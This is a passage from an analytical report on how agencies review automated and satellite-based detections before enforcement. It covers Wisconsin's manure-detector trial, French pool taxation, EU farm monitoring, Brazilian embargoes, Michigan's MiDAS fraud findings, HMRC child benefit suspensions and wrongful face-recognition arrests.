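During the trial, RegLab ran the detector up to twice a week on the land around known large farms, using 40,995 pictures in all. It sent the regulator every flag that scored above 0.5 and lay on a field where a large farm had permission to spread manure outside the restricted period. An official in the central office looked at these flags and dismissed any that seemed unlikely to be manure. Regional specialists then followed up the rest as they would a complaint from the public, by visiting fields, checking records and contacting farmers. Rothbacher and colleagues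 report the results:

| Stage | Cases | Share of all flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags sent to the regulator | 533 | 100% |
| Passed by desk review and followed up | 123 | 23% |
| Confirmed as manure | 64 | 12% |
| Found to be violations | 11 | 2% |

Goldstein's *Poopspotting* gives slightly different counts of 582 flags, 121 investigations and nine violations, based on a spreadsheet that the regulator released under a public records request. In another 22 cases, staff themselves abstained by not determining whether anyone had broken the law.

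The advocacy group sent volunteers to check flags without a desk review first. After each run of the detector, each of the 15 volunteers was supposed to receive the five highest-scoring flags within 25 kilometres, on any kind of field. The group received 536 flags, and volunteers visited 383 of the sites. They could see the field from a public road at 284 sites and found manure at 93, which is 33% of the fields they could see and 17% of all the flags. The volunteers drove about 4,300 miles and spent 175 hours on visits, or nearly two hours for each confirmed case.

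During practice runs earlier in the winter, volunteers had no mobile signal in many fields, so they relied on printed satellite pictures and lost track of which way was north. In response, RegLab added a compass mark, a road map and a summer photograph that showed nearby landmarks.

### Confidence scores and desk review

In both trials, higher-scoring flags were more likely to be manure, but the scores were badly calibrated. About 35% of flags scoring above 0.8 were confirmed, compared with under 10% of those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6.

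The true gap between scores and results may be smaller, because Rothbacher and colleagues calculated these rates from all the flags they sent, counting a flag as unconfirmed if the volunteers never saw the field. The volunteers saw 53% of the flagged fields, and this share varied little with the score. Allowing for the fields they missed, about two-thirds of the flags above 0.8 would have been manure, and fewer than a fifth of those between 0.5 and 0.6. The two-thirds figure is close to the 61% that Chugg and colleagues had found for scores of at least 0.75 when they judged pictures from 2022 by eye. The model is overconfident on either calculation. RegLab and the regulator had sensibly chosen the 0.5 threshold based on how many flags staff could handle and how many false ones they would tolerate, without treating the score as a probability.

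Desk review raised the confirmation rate from 12% of all flags to 52% of those that specialists followed up. The official had summer pictures of the same places, which made it easy to recognise shrubs, trees, buildings and roads. Among the flags that passed, most in every score band were manure, and low-scoring flags were confirmed as often as high-scoring ones, so the specialists had no reason to visit the high-scoring sites first.

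Desk review was good at removing false flags, but these figures don't measure how many real cases it also removed. The analysis counted all 410 flags that the regulator did not follow up as false, although nobody at the regulator had visited them. A small overlap between the two trials suggests that some of them were real. Of the 57 flags that went to both organisations, the group checked 24 that the regulator had not followed up, and found manure at eight.

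If a third of all 410 were manure, the regulator would have missed about 137 cases, more than twice as many as it confirmed, and the true share of flags showing manure would be 38%, not 12%. Twenty-four sites are too few to support that estimate, and they were not a random sample, because the group received the highest-scoring flags near its volunteers. The regulator could have estimated how many cases it missed by sending specialists to 50 randomly chosen dismissed flags.

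There is less reason to doubt the confirmations. Both organisations followed up five of the same flags and agreed on four. At the fifth, the regulator confirmed manure but the volunteer saw only snow, which may have fallen after the manure was spread.

### Manure that broke no law

The regulator found that 53 of the 64 confirmed cases were lawful:

| Regulator's finding | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Spread before 1 February | 27 |
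| Spread by a smaller farm | 23 |
| Lawful for technical reasons | 3 |
| Violation | 11 |

Even a detector that identified manure perfectly would therefore have flagged lawful spreading in 83% of these cases. Fining every farmer responsible would have made sense only if a missed violation was nearly five times as bad as a wrongful penalty. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because lawful and unlawful spreading received very similar scores. The unlawful patches were about twice as large on average, but this could be chance, because there were only 11 of them and sizes varied widely.

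The satellite picture does not show how many animals a farm has. One farmer caught by satellite milked about 770 cows, according to Goldstein, only 56 above the limit. The specialists contacted smaller farms to find out whose manure it was. One specialist also used local knowledge to rule out the only large farm in the area, because it produced liquid manure and the manure on the field was solid.

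A picture from February does not show when the manure arrived either, and melting snow can expose what a farmer spread in January. Here, though, earlier pictures could help. Rothbacher and colleagues went back through the satellite archive for all 27 cases that the regulator had accepted as earlier spreading:

| What the archive suggested | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Spread before February | 11 |
| Spread between 30 January and 1 February | 7 |
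| Spread in February | 5 |
| Unclear | 4 |

They concluded that at least 18 of the 27 had been spread by 1 February. Since the restriction begins on that date, some of the middle seven could have been a day late. The five that appeared to have been spread in February were not necessarily violations, because a smaller farm might have been responsible, but they suggest that the regulator accepted some incorrect explanations. Even if all nine unsupported cases were violations, the total would rise only from 11 to 20, about 4% of the flags.

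An agency could search the archive before contacting anyone. Removing the 18 supported cases would have raised the share of violations among confirmed cases from 17% to 24% and spared some farmers an inquiry. Farm size is harder to check this way because Wisconsin requires permits only for larger farms and has little information about the others.

### Why the two organisations disagreed

The regulator considered a flag useful if it led staff to a violation. It normally learns of one or two cases of illegal winter spreading a year through complaints, so the 11 violations found in the trial were a large increase. But finding them took 533 desk checks and 123 follow-ups, or about 11 follow-ups per violation. Ben Uvaas, the official who screened the flags, told Goldstein, "I just don't think the juice is worth the squeeze". The increase did not surprise him, given how much time staff had spent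 looking.

The regulator's staff saw some value in the exercise. It started conversations with farmers about the rules, and some staff thought repeating it every three to five years could be worthwhile. Others thought it might deter illegal spreading if farmers knew about the satellites. Staff also worried about losing the trust of farmers, whose cooperation they rely on.

The advocacy group was more positive because it wanted to know how much manure was on the snow, whether or not the law allowed it. The 23 cases from smaller farms took up the regulator's time without leading to enforcement, but the group saw them as evidence that the law leaves out a large source of pollution. Rothbacher and colleagues suggest that the group could visit flagged fields first and file complaints about the riskiest confirmed cases. This would reduce the regulator's work in confirming manure, but its specialists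 would still have to establish who had spread it and when.

The two organisations largely agreed on how well the model detected manure, but they defined success differently. The same flags had a confirmation rate of 12% if the aim was to find manure and 2% if it was to find violations. An agency that buys a detector because of the 12% figure may be disappointed by how few of its flags turn out to be violations.

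### Spreading that the trial missed

The trial provides little evidence of how much manure the model failed to flag. RegLab sent the regulator nothing that scored below 0.5, and the group's volunteers checked only 87 flags below that score. Rothbacher and colleagues calculate that a flag was 77 times as likely to show manure as a randomly chosen picture, but this assumes that none of the unflagged pictures showed any. Chugg and colleagues examined 120 pictures from 2022 in which the model had detected nothing, and about 4% showed manure. If the rate had been the same in 2023, a flag would have been only about three times as likely as a random picture to show manure. This comparison is rough because the pictures covered different areas in the two years, but it shows how heavily the figure of 77 depends on the assumption.

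The volunteers also found manure on 34 fields they had not been sent to. RegLab could locate 29 of these. Fourteen were outside the area it was searching, and two had received scores too low for follow-up. The model had missed the other 13, but when the researchers checked the satellite pictures themselves, they could see manure in only one. Many of the pictures were missing or of poor quality. Lowering the threshold would not catch fields without usable pictures, so an agency should record which fields these are and not count them as compliant.

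The model also depends on snow to make manure stand out, and Wisconsin had less snow than usual in early 2023. The results might differ in a snowier winter.

### After the trial

Uvaas told Goldstein that he did not expect the regulator to adopt the technology to enforce the rules on large farms. But he expected others to use it, and thought that easy access to satellite pictures could bring the regulator thousands of complaints. Someone at the regulator would then have to screen them, whether or not it used AI itself.

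The advocacy group planned to keep looking for ways governments and watchdog groups could use the model. By October 2026, it was using Google Earth to look for illegal spreading, according to *This Tech Used In Your Phone Is Busting Farmers For Spreading Manure* (Sayers, 2026), but this does not show that it still uses RegLab's detector. RegLab has published its code, and Stanford RegLab's *Land application field trial data* (2024) contains the flagged pictures, the regulator's desk decisions and the results of both sets of follow-ups. Another agency could use these to test its own reviewers before sending anyone to a farm.

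## Aerial and satellite monitoring in routine enforcement

The Wisconsin trial lasted one winter, but authorities elsewhere already check land from above routinely. French tax officials search aerial photographs for swimming pools, farm agencies in the European Union monitor crops by satellite, and Brazilian authorities order landowners to stop using cleared land on the evidence of satellite images.

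### France's search for undeclared pools

In France, a private swimming pool raises a home's property tax, and the owner has to declare it. In 2021 the tax office, the DGFiP, began testing a programme called Foncier innovant to find undeclared pools. A 2025 report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes how it works.

The national mapping institute photographs the whole country from aircraft every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. A model extracts the outlines of pools and buildings from the photographs, and a second program compares them with owners' declarations and lists the mismatches. An official in the local tax office then checks every mismatch. If the official agrees that a pool is missing from the tax records, the office writes to the owner to ask for a declaration. The bill can be up to four times the yearly tax, depending on when the pool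 was finished, and a late declaration can bring a fine of €150.

The trial covered nine of France's departments, which had about a fifth of the taxed pools on the mainland. According to the DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, published in August 2022, the trial added 20,356 pools to the tax rolls and raised nearly €10 million. More than 94% of the owners confirmed that their pool was taxable, which in a trial of this size would leave at most about 1,300 who did not. That number is only a rough guide to the officials' mistakes, because some of those owners may have disputed a tax they owed, and some who confirmed may have paid for an exempt pool.

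The tax office extended the search to the rest of the mainland in autumn 2022. By June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners.

### Accepting false flags to miss fewer pools

More than 60% of the model's detections are false, and the tax office told the deputies that this was deliberate. A stricter setting would have missed more untaxed property, which the office considered unfair to people who pay their taxes. It accepted the false detections because an official rejects them before the office takes any action.

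If the same share applied to the mismatches in the national campaign, officials dismissed at least 180,000 flags and sent 120,000 letters. The choice still makes sense, because a false flag that an official catches takes staff time but penalises nobody. In the trial, each confirmed pool brought in about €480 in the first year, including back tax. At a confirmation rate of 40%, an official has to check 2.5 flags on average to find one pool. Even if each check cost €20 (an invented figure), the office would spend €50 to collect €480, and it would break even with only one correct flag in 24.

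Frequent false flags may also keep reviewers alert, since people miss mistakes more easily when mistakes are rare. But at the same error rate, more false flags still lead to more wrong approvals. If officials wrongly approved 2% of 180,000 false flags, 3,600 people would receive letters about pools that did not exist or were not theirs.

When the model mistakes a farm tarpaulin or solar panel for a pool or roof, an official can often see the error by enlarging the photograph. A pool assigned to the wrong household is harder to catch, because the photograph shows a real pool and the official also has to check the property boundary. This error is especially likely when the pool is closer to the neighbour's house than to its owner's.

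As with manure in Wisconsin, the law depends on facts that the picture does not show. A pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and nobody could move it without demolishing it, regardless of its material or whether it contains water. The deputies found officials often had to discuss these details with the owner before deciding. They also thought some owners had acted in good faith, because a builder had told them the pool would not be taxable. They proposed requiring pool companies to explain the tax to customers.

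The 60% figure does not show how many pools the generous setting still misses, which only a random sample of unflagged properties could reveal.

### Withholding the system from a territory

The tax office left out France's overseas departments when it extended the search to the rest of the country. It was waiting for recent aerial photographs, and the algorithm had to learn not to identify the blue roofs of some buildings there as pools. The office told the deputies that it had solved these problems and could use the system overseas from the end of 2024.

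In November 2023 the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, criticised the programme for not covering Corsica and the overseas departments. It said this treated taxpayers unequally depending on where they lived, and wanted it to end quickly. The deputies found that the search had in fact reached Corsica in 2023, where the regional press reported more than 3,000 untaxed pools. The court was right about the overseas departments at the time.

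Leaving out a territory is a form of abstention, but it applies to everyone there, including people whose homes the model could have classified easily. The auditors argue that owners of undeclared pools overseas escaped a search that covered similar owners on the mainland. But using an unsuitable model would also have treated people unequally, because more overseas residents would have received mistaken letters. The better choice depends on how well officials could have caught the extra errors.

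If the original model had flagged 900 undeclared pools and 5,100 blue roofs, officials would have confirmed 15% of its flags and checked nearly seven for each pool they found. At the invented cost of €20 a check, each pool would have cost about €133 to find, still much less than the €480 that a pool brought in during the trial. On these figures, the office could have started earlier, provided it had the photographs and enough staff who knew what local roofs looked like. With too few staff, time spent checking blue roofs would have kept them from reaching real pools elsewhere in the queue.

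The delay probably cost less than it seems, because the tax office can charge up to four years of back tax when it finds a pool. If it finds a one-year-old pool two years late, it can still recover the missing tax, but if the pool was already more than four years old, each year of delay permanently loses a year's tax. An agency that withholds a system from a territory could reduce such losses by continuing ordinary checks there and publishing the test the system must pass before it is used there.

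### Fewer surveyors

France had the equivalent of 1,156 full-time surveyors for its land register at the start of 2015 and 816 ten years later, a fall of 29%. The numbers were already falling before the pool search began, so the programme cannot explain the whole decline, but it did give the remaining surveyors more checking to do.

Unions told the deputies they feared surveyors would spend their time verifying detections on a screen and lose the local expertise they bring to municipal tax committees. The tax office replied that it had reaffirmed the surveyors' role and recently increased recruitment. It also reported that staff in the Puy-de-Dôme department were reluctant at first but found that the system saved them time.

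Expertise will matter more in the programme's next phase. Since 2024 the office has used the model to look for undeclared buildings and update the land register's maps, working through a third of the departments at a time. Surveyors have until now measured buildings on the ground, but the model's outlines come from aerial photographs of the roof. The unions say these outlines are imprecise. If the office relies on them while employing fewer people who can measure a building, it will be less able to recognise mistakes.

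### Following farm payments through the season

The EU pays farmers according to the land they farm and what they do with it. National or regional paying agencies used to check farmers' claims by inspecting a small sample of farms. From 2018, some agencies tried using satellites to check every field in an area. This was the forerunner of the Area Monitoring System, which EU rules have required since 2023, although countries could wait until 2024 to make it fully operational.

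The European Court of Auditors' *Greater use of new imaging technologies needed in agri-monitoring, say EU Auditors* (2020) summarises an audit of these early checks. As the European Court of Auditors explained in the full report, two types of Sentinel satellite provide the pictures. One records visible and infrared light, with a new picture about every five days and pixels 10 metres across. The other uses radar, which works through cloud. Software follows how each parcel of land changes over the season and looks for signs of a particular crop or of events such as ploughing and mowing. It then compares the result with the farmer's claim and assigns a colour:

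- green, if the parcel appears to meet the conditions for payment
- yellow, if there is too little information or a possible breach
- red, if the parcel appears to break the conditions

A colour can change during the season. A meadow that the farmer has to mow stays yellow until the satellite signal shows mowing, then turns green. If it is still yellow as the deadline approaches, the agency can warn the farmer in time to mow.

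In the procedure used in Castile and León, a region of Spain, the model could clear a parcel or mark it yellow, but could not find a breach on its own. Queensland's camera system divides the work in the same way. The Spanish agency told the farmer about a possible breach, and the farmer could change the claim, withdraw it, or send evidence such as geotagged photographs. Experts examined that evidence and the satellite pictures, and visited the field if they were still unsure. In Flanders, by contrast, the model marked a parcel red when its result contradicted the farmer's declaration, and an inspector then visited.

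When farmers can correct their claims, a flag can be used to get errors fixed rather than punished. EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023) describes the aim as "not to track red lights but to make them disappear". A farmer who entered the wrong crop can amend the form without a penalty. A dishonest farmer can do the same after a warning, which somewhat weakens deterrence, but the correction still prevents the wrong payment, and that is the agency's most important task.

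### How much doubt is worth checking

The farm agencies worried most that the system would abstain too often. Nearly nine in ten of the 59 agencies that answered the auditors' survey considered too many yellow parcels a large or very large problem. Because the system covers every farm, even a small share of unclear cases could create more work than inspecting a sample of farms did.

Small fields caused much of the uncertainty. A field of 0.2 hectares covers only about 20 of the satellite's pixels, many of which may overlap its edges. In Denmark, small yellow fields made up 5.7% of all parcels but only 0.3% of the farmed area. Extensive grazing and greenhouse crops were also hard to see. A rule could therefore defer the same farmers' cases year after year because of their field size or type of farming. Agencies could reduce this burden by combining neighbouring fields with the same use, or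 by checking sharper aerial photographs before arranging a visit.

For the remaining yellow parcels, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre set the amount of checking by how much money was at stake:

| Estimated effect of the yellow parcels | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Less than €50 for a payment scheme | None required |
| More than €50 for a scheme, but less than €250 for the farmer | A sample of 5% |
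| More than €250 for the farmer | All affected farmers |

This applies the principle from the mathematics of deferral that a review should save more than it costs. If a visit costs €100 and half of the unclear claims are wrong, visiting a field to protect €50 loses money. The auditors noted that the Commission had studied inspection costs and existing legal limits before choosing €250, but had done no comparable analysis for €50.

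Under the procedure in Castile and León, the agency treated the unsampled 95% in the middle category as compliant and paid the farmers, but it marked these cases yellow for the next year to record its doubt.

The following figures cover the basic payment scheme in 2019:

| Agency | Parcels monitored | Red or yellow after automatic processing | Followed up at a desk | Followed up in the field |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
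| Flanders | 397,568 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Denmark | 506,717 | 11.2% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| Italy, six provinces | 718,692 | 3.3% | 1.0% | Unknown |
| Castile and León | 128,479 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Danish staff examined about 56,000 parcels at their desks and visited about 500, while Flemish inspectors visited about 4,000. The auditors attributed the differences in red and yellow parcels mainly to field sizes, the activities monitored and the methods each agency used. The table measures workload, not accuracy, so Denmark's larger share of doubtful parcels does not mean its system was worse. These results come from the early checks, and agencies may have changed their methods considerably since.

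### Tests of the farm system

The Joint Research Centre's guidance initially allowed no more than 5% of results to be false reds, in which the system found a breach although the farmer had claimed correctly. The initial limit for false greens, in which the system passed claims that failed the conditions, was 10% to 20%. The auditors were more concerned about false greens because they could lead to overpayments. They expected false reds to have little effect on the EU budget, since farmers would very probably contest them.

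That is a reasonable view of the budget, but it leaves the farmer to correct the mistake. The 5% limit could also allow very different numbers of errors, depending on what it is a share of. If it is a share of red parcels, one in 20 of them could be marked red wrongly. If it is a share of compliant parcels, and 2% of 100,000 parcels broke the rules, the system could mark 4,900 compliant parcels red, compared with at most 2,000 genuine breaches.

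The auditors found that the guidance did not specify how many parcels agencies should test, how to select them or what to report. The later rules require yearly quality assessments. These assessments test whether the system gives reliable information for annual reporting, particularly the correct number of hectares (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). They should also help countries find problems with individual payment schemes and conditions.

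A total can be accurate even when decisions about individual farmers are wrong. If an agency wrongly rejects 100 hectares on some farms (false reds) and wrongly accepts 100 hectares on others (false greens), its total is correct but both groups receive the wrong payment. The agency therefore needs to count the two kinds of error separately.

Agencies in Flanders and Castile and León trained their models partly on farmers' declarations, which is another reason to test the models on the ground. Occasional false declarations might make little difference, but if many farmers declare abandoned land as pasture, a model could learn to classify abandoned land as pasture. Testing the model against more declarations would miss this error, but visits to randomly chosen fields could reveal it.

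### Embargoes from satellite evidence in Brazil

An environmental embargo in Brazil bars the use of land where the authorities suspect an offence such as illegal clearing. It is a precautionary measure intended to stop the damage before the authorities decide on a punishment. Officials can issue one using satellite evidence, without first visiting the site. An embargo can restrict the owner's access to farm credit and lead buyers to refuse produce from the land.

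Supporters of remote enforcement value its speed. *Riscos da ofensiva legislativa contra a proteção ambiental* (2026), a briefing by Observatório do Clima, a network of environmental groups, argues that remote embargoes were central to the recent fall in deforestation. It also credits the destruction of equipment used in environmental offences, and it doesn't estimate the embargoes' effect. This explanation is plausible because an embargo cuts off income from cleared land, but the fall alone doesn't show how much forest the embargoes saved. A better test would compare later clearing on similar properties that received embargoes at different times.

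Landowners object that an embargo order can arrive before anyone has visited or asked for their side. Grecchi and Gonçalves (2026) report in *PL restringe fiscalizações* that Marussa Boldrin, the deputy who steered a bill on embargoes through the Chamber of Deputies, complained that producers wake up to find their properties embargoed with no chance to defend themselves. Satellite images can show that trees are gone, but not whether the owner had permission to remove them. The consequences for landowners grew in April 2026, when banks had to start using satellite deforestation data in rural credit decisions.

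The Chamber passed the bill, PL 2564/2025, on 20 May 2026. Grecchi and Gonçalves describe it as a ban on embargoes based only on satellite images. Observatório do Clima, which opposes the bill, says the approved text dropped the outright ban and instead requires authorities to notify the owner and allow time for explanations and documents. This description seems more accurate, because the wording Grecchi and Gonçalves quote also requires prior notice and a reasonable time for the owner to respond. Authorities could still issue a remote embargo, but only after giving the owner that chance to respond.

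The bill is not law. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2026) records that it went to Senator Jaques Wagner on 18 August 2026 for a report to the justice committee. It must then go to the environment committee.

### Notice before or after the order

A prior notice requirement makes the agency defer to the owner, who may have a permit that the agency has overlooked, but clearing can continue while the agency waits. Observatório do Clima says that on invaded public land there may be no identified owner to notify. Opponents in the Chamber said that remote sensing detects more than 90% of deforestation, so the rule would affect most enforcement.

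The strength of each side's argument depends on how often the alerts are right. Suppose illegal clearing advances by 2 hectares a day and the notice period is 20 days. If 90 of 100 alerts are correct, waiting allows another 3,600 hectares of forest to be cleared and spares 10 lawful owners a mistaken embargo. An immediate order is then the better choice unless sparing one owner is worth at least 360 hectares. If only half the alerts are correct, that figure drops to 40 hectares. An agency could replace these invented numbers with its own confirmation rate and the usual speed of clearing.

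Whether the agency should issue an embargo before or after a review may also depend on the case, which a single rule for every remote detection cannot take into account. If successive images show machines still expanding a clearing, the agency could issue the embargo immediately, promise a review within days, and lift the order automatically if nobody completed the review. If the clearing ended a year ago and no one has used the land since, asking for documents first would usually risk less forest.

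Two other bills deal with human supervision and how embargoes end. Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved PL 1.297/2026 on 4 November. The bill would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects in a national programme that uses AI and drones to monitor the environment. The Senate had passed PL 6.531/2025 in September and sent it to the Chamber. Senado Notícias' *Regularização ambiental* (2026) explains that this bill would let owners of embargoed land agree to stop the offence, repair the damage and return to compliance. This could help an owner who accepts the finding, but someone with a valid permit needs a quick way to show that there was no offence.

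### Oil slicks marked as uncertain

SkyTruth, an environmental organisation, runs a public map called Cerulean that uses satellite radar to detect possible oil slicks and link them to vessels or other sources. Slicks usually appear as dark patches on the sea, but natural phenomena can look similar. Users can ask an expert to check a slick or its suspected source. In *Verified Slicks*, SkyTruth promises a review within two weeks, or sooner for an urgent deadline.

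Confirmed slicks receive a blue tick, and false detections disappear from the default map. If an expert cannot decide, the detection stays visible and is marked as uncertain. SkyTruth assesses the source separately, so an expert can confirm the oil without accusing a particular ship. Sources that reviewers consider unrelated also stay visible, marked as unlikely to be responsible.

Keeping ambiguous slicks on the map lets others look for more evidence, such as a ship's log or a later image. Publishing an ambiguous accusation against a named person would be riskier. Cerulean does not impose penalties, but its users include journalists and maritime law enforcement. A company could lose business before an expert has checked a suspected link between its ship and a slick.

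Greenpeace Bulgaria used the service to identify 170 confirmed slicks in the Black Sea. People will tend to request reviews of incidents they already care about, so the share of reviewed detections that prove correct may differ from the share among all detections on the map.

### Who checks, and when

| System | Who reviews | Before which consequence | What happens to unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
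| French pools | A tax official checks every flag | Any letter or tax bill | The official discusses the details with the owner |
| EU farm payments | Agency experts, often with evidence from the farmer | A reduced payment | The agency follows up if enough money is at stake |
| Brazilian remote embargoes now | The agency, with the owner objecting afterwards | Final punishment, but the embargo can come before the owner responds | The owner may have to supply documents while the embargo stands |
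| Brazilian remote embargoes under PL 2564/2025 | The agency, after giving the owner a chance to respond | The embargo itself | The agency asks for explanations and documents first |
| SkyTruth | An expert, if a user requests it | No penalty, and detections are public before review | They stay marked as uncertain |

In all three enforcement systems, the person under suspicion can supply facts that the image doesn't show. A pool owner knows whether the pool is movable, and a farmer can photograph a crop that is too small for the satellite to identify. But asking them only helps if they receive the request, understand it and can answer. The French deputies found that many people struggled with the tax office's property website and its vocabulary, and recommended that owners always have a paper alternative.

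An agency should be careful about treating silence as agreement. If 1,000 people receive a query and 200 do not answer, some of the 200 may have no defence, but others may have moved house or misunderstood the letter. The agency could telephone or visit a random sample of them before penalising anyone who did not reply. If many turned out to have a permit or an exempt pool, the agency would know that its procedure was at fault and that a missing reply should not count as evidence of a violation.

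## Cases where human review failed or was missing

French pool owners and European farmers usually get a chance to respond before they lose money. In other cases, agencies have stopped payments, accused people of fraud or arrested them before anyone properly checked the facts. Official reviews, lawsuits and press investigations describe how this happened, but they cover failures far more often than successes, because a false match that a detective rejects rarely becomes news. These cases are therefore evidence of how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

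### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims and set penalties. MiDAS decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. To find fraud, the investigator had to establish both an overpayment and an attempt to cheat.

The agency later re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

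| Original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Only 56% of the findings in the second group survived. Penalising everyone in that group would make sense only if wrongly accusing someone of fraud were less than 1.3 times as bad as missing a fraud.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented many mistakes, but MiDAS did not refer cases at random, so the referred cases may already have been stronger. The agency's grouping may also be inexact, because three months earlier it had counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement.

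Many accounts give MiDAS a higher error rate than 85%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of fraud findings were wrong, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats the figure, but it comes from an early review of only some of the cases. The 85% figure is more reliable for decisions made by computer alone, because it covers all such decisions that people did not appeal.

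According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so they could still owe money. MiDAS had treated overpayment as fraud. A system that fined every patch of manure on snow would make a similar mistake, because some of that spreading is lawful.

The agency's interim update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why investigators missed so many errors. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had been involved and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had based the original finding on wages averaged over a whole quarter.

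Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks. If the agency has only the quarterly total and averages it, the person appears to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks they claimed benefits. An investigator who sees the same average will probably reach the same conclusion, however carefully they read the file. Only a weekly breakdown from the employer would reveal the mistake.

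The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging. The agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were slow to supply them, so some reversals mean that the fraud was unproven, not that the person was innocent. In another 15% of reversals, staff learned something new by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% the agency already had the relevant information, which had arrived after the decision.

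The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. The Ford School reports that people who sued over MiDAS waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement.

### Child benefit and airline records

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, kept staff involved in every decision to suspend child benefit but moved the most useful check to after the suspension.

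Child benefit is mainly for UK residents. To find claimants who had moved abroad, the Home Office compared HMRC's list with airline passenger records and reported anyone who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The records include people who booked a flight but cancelled the trip, and they miss the return journeys of people who fly out and come back by ferry. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore searched payroll tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, asked them for proof of residence and found 61% of them ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

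HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments before checking claims. But the same figure means about 1,400 eligible claimants in the pilot had their payments suspended while HMRC checked.

Before the national rollout, staff at a workshop in May 2025 moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. Nobody formally assessed the risks of the change. In an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, the Treasury said the change was made to streamline the process.

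By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It eventually confirmed about 14,000 of them (59%) as eligible and about 9,000 (38%) as ineligible, with the rest unresolved. Some of the 59% may not have qualified, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It also ended payments to people who did not reply within a month, so some of the 38% may have been eligible.

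Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the damage. When HMRC brought back a simpler version at the end of October, it restored 5,327 payments, about 38% of the payments that eligible claimants had lost. The check would probably not have helped most of the other claimants. Some had returned home to Northern Ireland across the land border from Ireland, and the airline records did not cover that crossing. The search also went back five years instead of one, as in the pilot, and HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the matches more likely to include parents whose child was born after they had supposedly left the country.

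HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension manually. Manual suspension is a weak safeguard if staff have only the travel match and a few basic checks to rely on. The claimant was best placed to correct a mistake, but HMRC asked for their evidence in the same letter that told them their payments had stopped. For trips to most European countries, the letter was 14 pages long and contained more than 70 questions.

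Asking claimants before stopping their payments would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimated the rollout saved. Paying 9,000 ineligible claimants four more weeks of benefit would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two, at 2026–27 rates.

A rise in calls from claimants was also an early sign of trouble. The auditors' weekly figures show that these calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC tracked savings and the number of ineligible claims but had no target for claimants' experience. It opened more than half of its enquiries after the rise and did not stop until the end of October. Choosing a stopping point is easier in hindsight, but an agency can set one in advance and start slowly enough to act on it.

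HMRC was more cautious when it restarted enquiries in March 2026. It opened 50 a week, checked payroll records first and gave claimants a month to respond before suspending payments. By April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### Arrests after face matches

Like the Home Office, American police departments often tell officers to treat a face match only as a lead. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated whether officers follow this rule. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of these shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 23 departments were detailed enough to judge, and 15 of those departments had arrested people without any independent evidence. Fortune (2025) adds that officers in most of these cases had not gathered basic information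 such as alibis. Because the figures are for departments rather than arrests, they don't show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence.

Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented several people in such cases, listed 14 known wrongful arrests in 2026. One of those arrested was Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail over fraudulent withdrawals from banks in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent a security-camera picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with her name.

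A bank investigator told police in one county that a woman's name had come from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. This made a single software match look like an identification by another police force. Detectives compared the photographs and thought she resembled the suspect, but they did not check whether she could have been in Maryland. Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time.

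As with the British searches, the detectives' comparison added little because the software picks out lookalikes. Witnesses also struggle to tell a lookalike from the culprit. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups in which police showed a witness the matched photograph among others that looked less like the culprit.

A line-up can add little evidence that a match is correct if the suspect looks much more like the culprit than the other people in it do. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all matches are correct and that a witness picks a guilty suspect from six photographs 80% of the time. If the resemblance leads the witness to pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt only from 50% to 57%. If an innocent suspect were no more likely to be picked than anyone else in the line-up, the probability would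 rise to 83%.

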